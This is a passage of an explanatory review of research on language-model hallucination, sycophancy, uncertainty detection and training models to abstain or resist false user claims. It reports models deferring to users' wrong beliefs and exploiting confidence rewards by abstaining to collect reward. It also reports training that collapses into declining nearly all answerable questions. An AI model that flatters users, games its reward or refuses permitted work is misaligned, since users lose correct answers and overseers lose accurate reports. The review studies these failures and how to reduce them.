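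Errors from ignorance need outside information, but even that often fails to correct them. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Only the methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the errors that no rewording had fixed, and they corrected only about 20% of the ones they detected. These methods did better on errors that a rewording could fix. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added information often didn't include the missing fact.

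### Measuring uncertainty from repeated answers

Developers often can't check an answer against a source, so they look for signs that the model is unsure. One measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) explains that the measure assumes a model's answers to the same question will differ in meaning if it is uncertain, but only in wording if it is confident.

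The calculation has three steps. The developer samples several answers to the same prompt, puts answers with the same meaning into one group, and computes the entropy of the groups. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, two answers belong together if each implies the other. If group *k* contains a share *p*ₖ of the answers, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Suppose a model answers the question about Adam Kalai's birthday five times, with "3 July", "July 3rd", "15 June", "1 January" and "9 March". The first two mean the same, so there are four groups, with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is

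−0.4 ln 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 1.33.

The highest possible value for five answers is ln 5, or about 1.61, so 1.33 is a clear warning that the model is guessing.

Now suppose a user says they believe the capital of Australia is Sydney, and all five replies agree with them. There is one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for five replies of "Canberra" to the plain question. The user's claim is in the prompt for every sample, so it can push all of them towards the same wrong answer.

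Entropy is better at revealing an error induced by a user's false belief when that belief only partly shifts the model's answers. If a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10%, the entropy is about 0.33 nats. If the user's belief raises the share of "Sydney" to 60%, the entropy rises to 0.67. But if it raises the share to 95%, the entropy falls to 0.20, lower than when the model was mostly correct.

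Low entropy can also mean that the model has declined to answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to abstain say "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy becomes less useful for finding falsehoods as models learn to abstain.

Spontaneous errors can be just as uniform as planted ones. *HACK* reports that 9% to 43% of errors despite knowledge occurred with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. It measured certainty by semantic entropy, by the probability of the answer's first token, and by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's. For each measure, it set the threshold for high certainty at the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Here too, errors were more confident after post-training. About a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in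 the base version of Mistral and at least 0.9 in the post-trained version.

The high-certainty errors also tended to recur across prompts. On the web-search questions, the sets of these errors from different prompts overlapped about two to five times as much as random sets of errors did, so the high-certainty errors are unlikely to be noise.

Some of these confident errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In an example from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Gemma had to name the measure of the number of different species in an area. It first gave the accepted answer, "biodiversity". Under another prompt it answered "species richness", with a semantic entropy of 0, and the paper counted this as a hallucination. But "species richness" is the ecologists' term for exactly that number. The recurrence of these errors across prompts doesn't rule out a faulty key, which would also produce confident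 and consistent "errors".

### When a falsehood is already in the text

The Sydney example implies that repeated sampling will miss induced errors, but one test with false premises seems to contradict this. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) studied Apple's on-device model for developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The model confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. Its reported confidence didn't help identify errors, because on factual questions it averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

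The team then sampled five answers to each question and had the system abstain when the answers differed too much. On 76 questions with false premises, this cut confident confabulation from 75.0% to 2.6%.

Some questions contain a falsehood but no answer, such as "Who designed the royal palace in Canberra?", which asks about a building that doesn't exist. The model has to invent a name or a date to answer them, and its inventions vary. A user who says that Australia's capital is Sydney has already supplied the wrong answer, so the model has nothing to invent. The prediction should therefore apply only to prompts that supply an answer.

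The question "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" falls between the two kinds. A model's reasons may differ from one sample to the next, but so would true reasons for choosing Canberra, and every reply might still accept that Sydney is the capital. The entropy of the replies would therefore be little help in detecting the false premise.

On 103 ordinary factual questions, sampling reduced the number of confident errors from 59 to 5, but it also reduced the number of right answers from 44 to about 24. The system abstained on 72% of these questions and on 97% of the false-premise questions, so much of its success with false premises may come from a general tendency to abstain.

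A model's own earlier mistakes provide a closer test of what happens once a specific falsehood is in the text. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had Qwen3 models write long factual answers and checked each claim against the web. A claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model, rising to 1.71 in the 8B model. Yet semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a series (0.167 compared with 0.255 in the 8B model). These later false claims outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one.

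These errors are spontaneous by the definition used so far, because the user's prompt contains nothing false. But when the model writes the second claim, the first is already in the text it reads, just as a user's false statement would be. Entropy may have dropped partly because any text becomes more predictable as it goes on. The measure also stayed above zero, so it became less sensitive but did not fail completely.

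Detection can be poor even when the prompt contains no falsehood. On Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of similar scientists, detectors based on uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.58 with Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance. A checker given the scientists' full profiles scored 0.987. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) cites a score of 0.70 for semantic entropy on more ordinary questions that combine several facts, though with a different model. The model has often learned the separate facts about the scientists it confuses, so its confidence is a poor guide to these errors, whether or not the prompt is misleading.

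### Asking again without the claim

For user pressure, the natural comparison is between a model's uncertainty with and without the user's suggestion, as in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). Sampling only with the suggestion present has the weakness described above. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts several hallucination detectors to sycophancy, also notes that an answer's likelihood when the prompt contains the suggestion can't distinguish compliance from a justified change of mind.

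Dutta and colleagues took 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer and asked the question again, with either the full conversation or a neutral history in the prompt. The model answered 16 correctly with the full conversation and 42 with the neutral history. The difference was not statistically reliable in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested, which often recovered the right answer even with the pressure still in the prompt.

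Removing only the pressure was much less effective. When the team kept the original question and Llama's correct answer, the model got 23 of the 46 right. The final prompt told it to answer again and disregard earlier claims. Since its correct answer was the only claim left, that instruction may have worked as mild pushback against it.

### Confidence before and after a challenge

A model's confidence before it is challenged helps predict whether it will give way. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right. They had invented the other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy themselves. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it gave the two options,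 adjusted to match its actual accuracy.

By Bayes' rule, if Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Gemma's confidence should fall to about 63%, so it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if its initial confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma usually switched when the second prompt hid its first answer.

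| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss when there are two options, but it could still overturn an answer that Gemma gave with 70% confidence. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required, compared with 1.10 times for supporting advice.

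Seeing its own first answer, by contrast, made Gemma more confident, even when it received no advice. When advice opposed its first answer, Gemma changed that answer 85.0% of the time if it was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. In an easier task about even numbers, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw.

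The advice came from another model, so a tendency to please the user can't explain the excessive response to disagreement. Pushback may therefore change answers partly because models overreact to contradiction from any source. The results also fit those of Seo and colleagues, who found that wrong suggestions overturn more answers on hard questions. Models are most likely to make errors on facts they hold weakly, both with and without pressure.

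In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used Bayes' rule to separate the effect of a user's belief from the effect of anybody's belief. They asked six models to forecast how conversations would end and to judge whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. Each model estimated the probability of an outcome given some evidence, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with a statement that either the user ("I believe") or a named third person believed the outcome would occur.

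Every model moved further towards a stated belief when it was attributed to the user instead of a third person, but the size of the shift varied widely. GPT-4o-mini mostly behaved as if any opinion were evidence. A third person's belief raised the log-odds by 0.32, and making it the user's belief added only 0.08, enough to move 50% to about 52%. Llama 3.2 1B responded specifically to the user. A third person's belief had almost no effect, but making it the user's added 1.16, enough to move 50% to 76%.

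The researchers judged whether such movement was justified by asking each model for the other probabilities in Bayes' rule and computing the estimate that followed from its own figures. Suppose a model assigns an outcome a 50% chance, and gives the evidence a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome occurs and a 30% chance otherwise. Its estimate should be 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 67%. If a user's belief raises the model's estimate from 75% to 85%, its error grows, but a rise from 55% to 65% shrinks the error, even though the model moves toward the user's belief in both cases.

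In GPT-4o-mini, the error rose by 0.097 in cases of overestimation and fell by 0.104 in cases of underestimation, so the average barely changed. Raising an estimate that is already too high necessarily increases its error. A model can therefore defer a good deal even when its average error stays about the same.

The same caution applies to Atwell and colleagues' proposed training method. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates, which cut the extra effect of a user's belief over a third person's from 1.16 to 0.12. But this gap narrowed largely because the third person's effect rose from about zero to 0.66. The total shift under a user's belief fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. All three tasks also involve uncertain or subjective judgements, so the results don't establish whether the method would help a model keep a fact it knows.

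### Do detectors for one kind work on the other?

If induced and spontaneous errors look alike inside a model, a probe trained on one should detect the other. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on errors that followed the false question-and-answer pairs and tested it on the story about Alice and Bob. In layer 15, it was about five percentage points less accurate than a probe trained on the story, but still well above chance. The right and wrong answers in each test came from the same kind of prompt, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the prompt's wording.

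This is some evidence that errors despite knowledge look similar whether or not the prompt contains falsehoods. Errors despite knowledge could, however, be partly distinguished from errors from ignorance. A classifier sorted answers into these two kinds of error and correct answers, a task where chance is 33%. It was right 60% to 70% of the time with the false pairs and about half the time with the milder prompts. It may have relied partly on topic, since questions that a model never gets right tend to be about obscure subjects.

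Simhi and colleagues also found that probes trained on a shared set of wrong answers always did worse than probes trained on the model's own errors. This may explain much of the less favourable result from Laraspata and colleagues, who tested their probe on answers that other models had written. The H-neuron classifiers, which transferred better, were trained on each model's own errors.

Simhi and colleagues didn't test their probes on conversations where the user states a wrong belief or pushes back. Such a test would train probes on neutral questions the model gets wrong, then apply them to cases where the model abandons its answer under pressure. The training errors should be split into those where the model hasn't stored the fact and those where it has but still answers wrongly. If only a probe trained on the second group worked on sycophantic answers, both kinds of error would involve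 failing to use a stored fact, and a general tendency to invent answers would be a less likely explanation.

### Which division points to a remedy

What a model knows is a better guide to what a remedy should achieve than whether the error was induced or spontaneous. If the model has stored the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, the remedy should lead it to say so, whether a user's suggestion or an unlucky wording caused the error. If it has never learned Kalai's birthday, it should abstain or look the date up, whether or not a user has suggested one. A developer who knows only that an error was induced can't tell which of these replies to train for.

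The prompt is the better guide to how to find out. For an induced error, the developer has to remove the false claim before testing what the model knows, or every sample may repeat it. Asking the neutral question several times then separates three cases:

| Replies to the neutral question | Likely problem | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | The model failed to use what it knows | Train it to keep the answer under other wordings or under pressure |
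| Scattered and mostly wrong | The model is guessing | Train it to abstain, or supply a source |
| The same wrong answer each time | It may have learned a falsehood | Check the answer key, then supply a reliable source |

A model's certainty mainly affects whether a developer will notice its error. *HACK* compared remedies and found that methods that abstain when the model is unsure did well overall, but much worse when the model was confidently wrong despite knowing the right answer. Probes on the model's activations performed more consistently. When the share of these confident errors in a probe's training data was raised to 65%, the probe did better still on such errors and beat existing methods by 1% to 5%.

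## Training a model to decline when it does not know

Developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" by fine-tuning it on examples. Teaching it when to say so is harder, because when it should depends on what that model has stored.

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, uses the model's own failures to choose which questions it should learn to decline. In the version that *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used for comparison, the developer samples 256 answers to each training question. If all of them are wrong, the developer replaces the correct answer with "I don't know", then fine-tunes the model on the whole set. One right answer in 256 is enough to keep the original answer, so R-Tuning still trains the model to answer some questions it almost always gets wrong. The labels also go out of date, since training changes which questions the model can answer.

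### Ranking abstention between right and wrong

Reinforcement learning can do without these labels. The model attempts each question several times, and the developer only has to decide what each outcome earns. Suppose a right answer earns *R*, an abstention *A* and a wrong answer *W*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns more on average than abstaining when

*p* > (*A* − *W*)/(*R* − *W*).

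Ordinary grading gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer (*A* = *W*), so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an adjustable score *c* for an abstention. The table shows how the best policy changes with the scoring rule.

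| Rule | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if *p* is above | Best choice at *p* = 40% | Best choice at *p* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% | Answer | Answer |
| TruthRL, abstention penalised | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% | Answer | Answer |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | Abstain | Answer |
| TruthRL, abstention rewarded | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% | Abstain | Abstain |
| Arora and colleagues, *c* = 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 80% | Abstain | Abstain |

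The second row gives abstention a higher reward than an error, yet a model that is only 40% likely to be right should still guess, because the size of the gaps between the rewards matters as well as their order.

### What TruthRL changed

TruthRL uses a common training algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of replies to one question and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

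Training makes a reply more likely when it has a positive advantage, meaning that its reward is above the group's mean. Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one abstention. TruthRL's rule gives a mean reward of −0.75, so the abstention is above the mean and becomes more likely. The accuracy-only rule gives all four replies −1, so none is above the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

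Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives Llama's average results, in percent, when it had to answer from memory.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, only a prompt that allows "I don't know" | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
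| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

R-Tuning and TruthRL made the model abstain about equally often, but TruthRL made it much better at selecting which questions to decline, so it preserved far more right answers. The loss of right answers was larger for Qwen, whose share fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. When the prompt included retrieved documents, TruthRL raised Llama's share of right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its share of wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%.

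Wei and colleagues also tested the two variants in the reward table on CRAG with retrieved documents. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 lowered the share of wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 6.1 points. They conclude that the neutral reward of 0 is best, but their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward under the neutral rule. A hospital that considers one error worse than several unanswered questions might prefer a reward of 0.5.

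### How a sensible reward can teach a model to refuse everything

Suppose the reward for declining, *c*, is 0.4 and a model solves 10% of its training problems. It earns 0.1 on average if it attempts them all and 0.4 if it declines them all, so training quickly pushes it towards declining. Once it declines almost everything, it rarely produces a right answer for training to reinforce. Arora and colleagues prove that, under the usual training method, the push away from this behaviour shrinks in proportion to the probability the model still gives to other outcomes. Their 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended up declining every training problem at *c* = 0.4.

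This may also explain a failure in TruthRL. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with simple matching rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes the model look less capable than it is, so abstaining looks better than answering.

Arora and colleagues avoid the collapse by maximising

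(1 − *c*) log P(right) + *c* log P(not wrong).

The first logarithm falls without limit as the probability of a right answer approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that declines everything to attempt answers. If attempts at a question succeed with a fixed probability *p* below *c*, the expression is highest when the model attempts the question (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. For *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, that is 40% of the time, whereas the plain reward is highest when the model never attempts it. The method therefore allows some risky attempts to keep training stable.

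They trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own value of *c*, and added a sentence to each problem to match the level. For *c* = 0.8, the sentence was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at *c* = 0 and 8.9% at *c* = 0.8, while its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Since it solved at most 20.9% of the problems at *c* = 0, it must have declined at least 73% of them at *c* = 0.8.

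### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach leaves the model free to answer everything but has it state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. RLCR, which Arora and colleagues used as a baseline, gives

reward = *y* − (*y* − *q*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. At that value of *q* the average reward is *p*², so finding better answers also pays. A developer can then hide any answer whose stated confidence is below a chosen level. Arora and colleagues report that their own method produced more right answers at lower error rates across the whole range of settings.

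Without separate credit for correct answers, a confidence reward can favour deliberate errors. SaySelf's reward, as Wei and colleagues summarise it, is 1 − 2(*y* − *q*)². An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 1. Under RLCR, the honest answer earns 0.25 and the deliberate error earns nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do exploit some confidence rewards, often by abstaining, because the experiments counted an abstention as a wrong answer. These abstentions looked like honesty about ignorance but were a way to collect the reward. Less accurate models generally abstained more.

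### Excessive refusal and who sets the threshold

The most common failure of abstention training is that the model declines questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The R-Tuned model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. It had apparently learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar kinds of question, whether or not it could answer them. The TruthRL model avoided this failure, declining 2.7% and solving 84.6%.

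Some later methods correct for over-refusal during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates how likely the model is to get each question right and gives a smaller reward for declining the easy ones. It also adjusts the reward when the model declines too much or too little overall. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly derive an abstention reward of 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This reward is 1 for a question the model never gets right and −1 for one it always gets right. But the average reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, so the threshold for answering stays at 50%, and only the size of the incentive changes. TIAR had better abstention scores than TruthRL on just over half of the datasets (17 of 31).

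*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses a stronger penalty. If a question has an answer, the model loses a point for saying "I don't know" but nothing for answering wrongly. If the question is unanswerable, for a reason such as a missing detail or a false premise, abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is wrong. A model following this rule should guess when asked for Kalai's birthday, because that question certainly has an answer. "Abstention training" can therefore either discourage or encourage spontaneous confabulation, though the extra credit for a correct explanation is closer to the remedy needed for the question about Sydney.

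A common reply to complaints about excessive refusal is that users should choose the threshold, because no single one suits everyone. Someone brainstorming quiz answers may want every guess, while a pharmacist may want none. Arora and colleagues' five sentences already let the user choose. Pan and colleagues describe another method, by Jiayun Wu and others, in which the user states a risk level *t* and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1. By the formula above, the model should then answer only if *p* exceeds *t*. In other methods, the developer chooses the setting. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model can stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward, and the size of that reward controls how often it stops. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut errors considerably without a severe loss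 of accuracy, especially in larger models.

An adjustable threshold avoids the problem of one fixed level of caution, but it can't correct a poor estimate of *p*. The prompt also sets the threshold, and the sentence for *c* = 0 encourages the model to try to answer even when unsure, so a user can bring back the guessing that training removed.

### Does the training carry over to false premises?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the best place to look for an effect on induced errors because it covers both kinds of question. It sorts 20 datasets into six scenarios, including questions whose answers nobody knows and questions with false premises. Correcting a false premise counts as abstaining, so "Australia's capital is Canberra" would count as an abstention when the model is asked why Australia chose Sydney as its capital. The main measure is recall, the share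 of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

On the benchmark, training two models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining than the ordinary chat models they came from. Abstention recall fell from 66% to 46% for the version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and from 71% to 43% for s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5 32B. Both became more accurate on answerable questions. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

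Reasoning itself may not lower recall. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. In Tülu 3, the last stage of reinforcement learning lowered recall by only one or two points. Arora and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on mathematics to train their model, but gave it credit for abstaining. Its F1 score on AbstentionBench, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that were warranted, rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. A comparable chat model scored 0.590.

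That is encouraging evidence of transfer from mathematics to other subjects, but the average covers all kinds of question, so it doesn't show how much the model improved on false premises. The cautious sentence in the prompt may also have helped by itself, since Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention without any training, just by describing in a system prompt when to abstain.

Pan and colleagues give the separate scores. They trained two models on 656 CRAG questions with five methods, and also tested three commercial models. The table shows recall for two of the methods and for the commercial models.

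| Model | Unknown answers | False premises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after R-Tuning | 95.7% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after TruthRL | 100% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 8B after R-Tuning | 100% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3 8B after TruthRL | 100% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 82.6% | 66.7% |

After the same training, Llama declined nearly every question with an unknown answer but accepted more than half of the false premises. Its recall on false premises was between 45.6% and 47.0% with all five methods, although the methods work quite differently. At first sight, this suggests that abstention training stops a model from inventing answers it does not know but not from accepting false premises.

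But the results don't include the models' scores before training. Kirichenko and colleagues found near-perfect recall on this set of unknown-answer questions in models without such training, so the gap may have existed before training. Judging by the percentages, the set also has only about 23 questions that call for abstention. Qwen's much higher scores on false premises could come from its earlier training, or from a general tendency to abstain, since 28% of the R-Tuned Qwen's abstentions on this set were unwarranted.

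The commercial models in the table, which date from late 2025, had the same gap, though it was smaller for Gemini 3. Their successors may do better. Pan and colleagues also report low recall for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on questions whose answers had recently changed, and attribute GPT-5.2's result to overconfidence. AbstentionBench classes these questions as unanswerable because their answers changed in late 2024, after the models it originally tested had finished pretraining, but a newer model may simply know the new answers.

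One method that involves no training did help with both kinds of question. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) has a model consider several aspects of a question before deciding whether to answer. Accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points on questions with unknown answers and by 7 to 18 points on questions with false premises. So one remedy can reduce both failures, but making a model examine the question more closely may work differently from making it less willing to answer.

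### When the prompt supplies the answer

Abstention training teaches a model to decline when its answer is likely to be wrong. It can prevent an induced error only if the model's activations still contain some sign of doubt. If a user's claim has raised the model's internal estimate that "Sydney" is right by enough, a confidence threshold of 50% or even 80% won't stop the answer, just as uncertainty measures can miss an error made with high certainty.

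When the model knows Australia's capital, abstaining would be only second best, and TruthRL's reward would rank "Canberra" above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above "Sydney". But training can favor one reply over another only if the model produces both. If every reply in a group is "Sydney", each earns −1 and every advantage is zero, so adding such prompts to the training data would help only where the model sometimes resists the user.

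Even accurate context can make a model less likely to decline. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, each question begins with a scenario about a player. When the researchers removed the scenarios, ten models correctly declined 57.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 50.9%, and the models attempted almost the same share of answerable questions. Part of the effect may come from retrieval, since the scenario often led the system to retrieve the passage it was based on, which gave the model material that looked relevant. Results from training on questions without context may therefore overstate how well a model will abstain in a longer conversation.

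Wei and colleagues came closest to testing suggested answers. They used CRAG questions that name two candidates and ask, for example, which is larger. On these questions, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right candidate more often. But the questions don't present either candidate as correct, so they don't test whether a model defers to a suggested answer. Wei and colleagues also instructed their models to answer "invalid question" when a question had a false premise, but they don't report a separate score for such questions.

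An experiment in the opposite direction was inconclusive. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded Qwen3 8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model's confidence became a slightly worse guide to its accuracy, but the change was not statistically significant. The training also rewarded confident wording directly, so even a clear result would not have shown that learning to agree makes a model overconfident.

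None of these studies tested whether a model trained to abstain on neutral questions becomes less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or give in to pushback. Such training is most likely to help when the model doesn't know the answer, as when a user suggests a date for Kalai's birthday, because "I don't know" is still the right reply. If training reduced errors in that case but not when a user names the wrong capital of Australia, it would have taught the model to recognise when it doesn't know something, but not to resist users' false suggestions.

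Abstention training could even be a disadvantage when users push back. A model that has learned that "I don't know" is safe might switch to it when a user challenges a correct answer. It would state no falsehood, but the user would lose the right answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation covers only single questions, not conversations.

The missing test would be fairly easy to run, because Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both trained Llama 3.1 8B to abstain, and Shapira and colleagues tested the same model for deference. Without abstention training, the model gave up its right answer on 54.2% of questions when users expressed their beliefs in natural wording. Giving the same prompts to the trained versions, and counting right answers, falsehoods and abstentions separately, would show whether learning to abstain affects deference.

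## Training a model to resist false input without ignoring true corrections

Besides teaching models to abstain, developers have trained them directly on prompts that contain false claims.

Current models differ widely in how well they resist false claims. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student solutions to problems in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest, along with the student's claim that the work was wrong. On problems the models had solved themselves, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct work 1.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5%. Three open-weight models did so 34.6% of the time overall. As with Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon's low rate may only mean that it rarely accepts any objection, valid or not.

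### Making the user's opinion irrelevant

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on conversations generated by a program. The program took labelled examples from 17 public datasets, such as a film review marked as positive, and turned each into a true or false claim. It then put the claim into a template in which a user agrees or disagrees with it and asks for the model's view. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true.

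In this data, the user is right half the time on two-way questions. The earlier formula for how far a source should shift the odds gives *L* = 1 for such a source, so the model should learn to give the user's opinion no weight. That is too little for real users who are right more often than chance.

The researchers also asked each model about the claims without the user's opinion, and dropped any claims it got wrong. They reasoned that a model can't learn to put truth ahead of opinion if it doesn't know the truth. After training, the 62-billion-parameter model scored close to 100% on the main test with this filter but behaved erratically without it.

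That test consisted of 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, which the user claimed to believe. Before training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all these sums when the user gave no opinion, but every model tended to agree when the user claimed to believe them. After training, the larger models rejected almost all of them, while the smallest agreed with every one. The training didn't lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

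But every sum in the test was wrong, so a model that always disagreed would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test correct sums. In a preliminary trial, the models couldn't reliably recognise correct sums even without an opinion in the prompt.

### Copying the answer to the neutral question

Consistency training pairs a neutral question with a loaded version of it and teaches the model to treat the loaded version like the neutral one. It needs no labels for what is true. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of it at Google DeepMind.

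In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced, the model first answers the neutral question. Fine-tuning then makes it give that answer, *y*, to the loaded question by minimising

−log P(*y* | loaded question).

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the activations instead. It minimises the average of

‖*h*(loaded) − *h*₀(neutral)‖²,

where *h*₀ stands for the activations of the model before training. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, after the misleading addition.

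A typical loaded prompt begins "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and then asks for 2 + 2, with 5 as option A. The table shows BCT's results on MMLU questions, in percent.

| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Right on the plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 → 61.7 | 61.0 → 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 80.0 | 76.9 → 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 → 74.0 | 65.9 → 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 → 79.5 | 81.4 → 82.3 |
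| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 89.2 | 90.3 → 89.1 |

ACT did about as well on the Gemma models but barely helped Gemini, which went from 86.0% to 86.7%. The source of the target answers also mattered. Fine-tuning Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy on plain questions to 66.4%.

Training these models to resist users with BCT hardly changed their accuracy on plain questions. This is weak evidence on whether the two failures share a mechanism, because consistency training takes the neutral answers as its standard and doesn't push them towards the truth.

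### One known fact and one unknown fact

Suppose consistency training works perfectly, so that a model gives the same distribution of replies to a loaded question as to the neutral one. When asked neutrally for Australia's capital, the model is wrong 3% of the time. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, it guesses among 365 dates and is wrong 99.7% of the time. Suppose also that before training, the model repeated a date suggested by the user in 80% of its replies. The table shows how often the model would then be wrong.

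| Prompt | Before training | After perfect training |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, user suggests Sydney | 60% | 3% |
| Capital, user suggests Canberra | 1% | 3% |
| Birthday, user suggests a wrong date | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Birthday, user gives the right date | 20% | 99.7% |

After training, the user's claim no longer affects the model's reply, so it can't induce an error in either case. This solves the problem for the question about the capital. For the question about the birthday, the model replaces the user's wrong date with a wrong date of its own, and it also ignores the right date when a user supplies it.

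Irpan and colleagues say their method assumes the model already behaves well on the neutral prompt. They also point out that it enforces consistency even on questions the model gets wrong, unlike Wei's method. Wei's filter would have removed the birthday question, but developers can use that filter only when they have the right answers.

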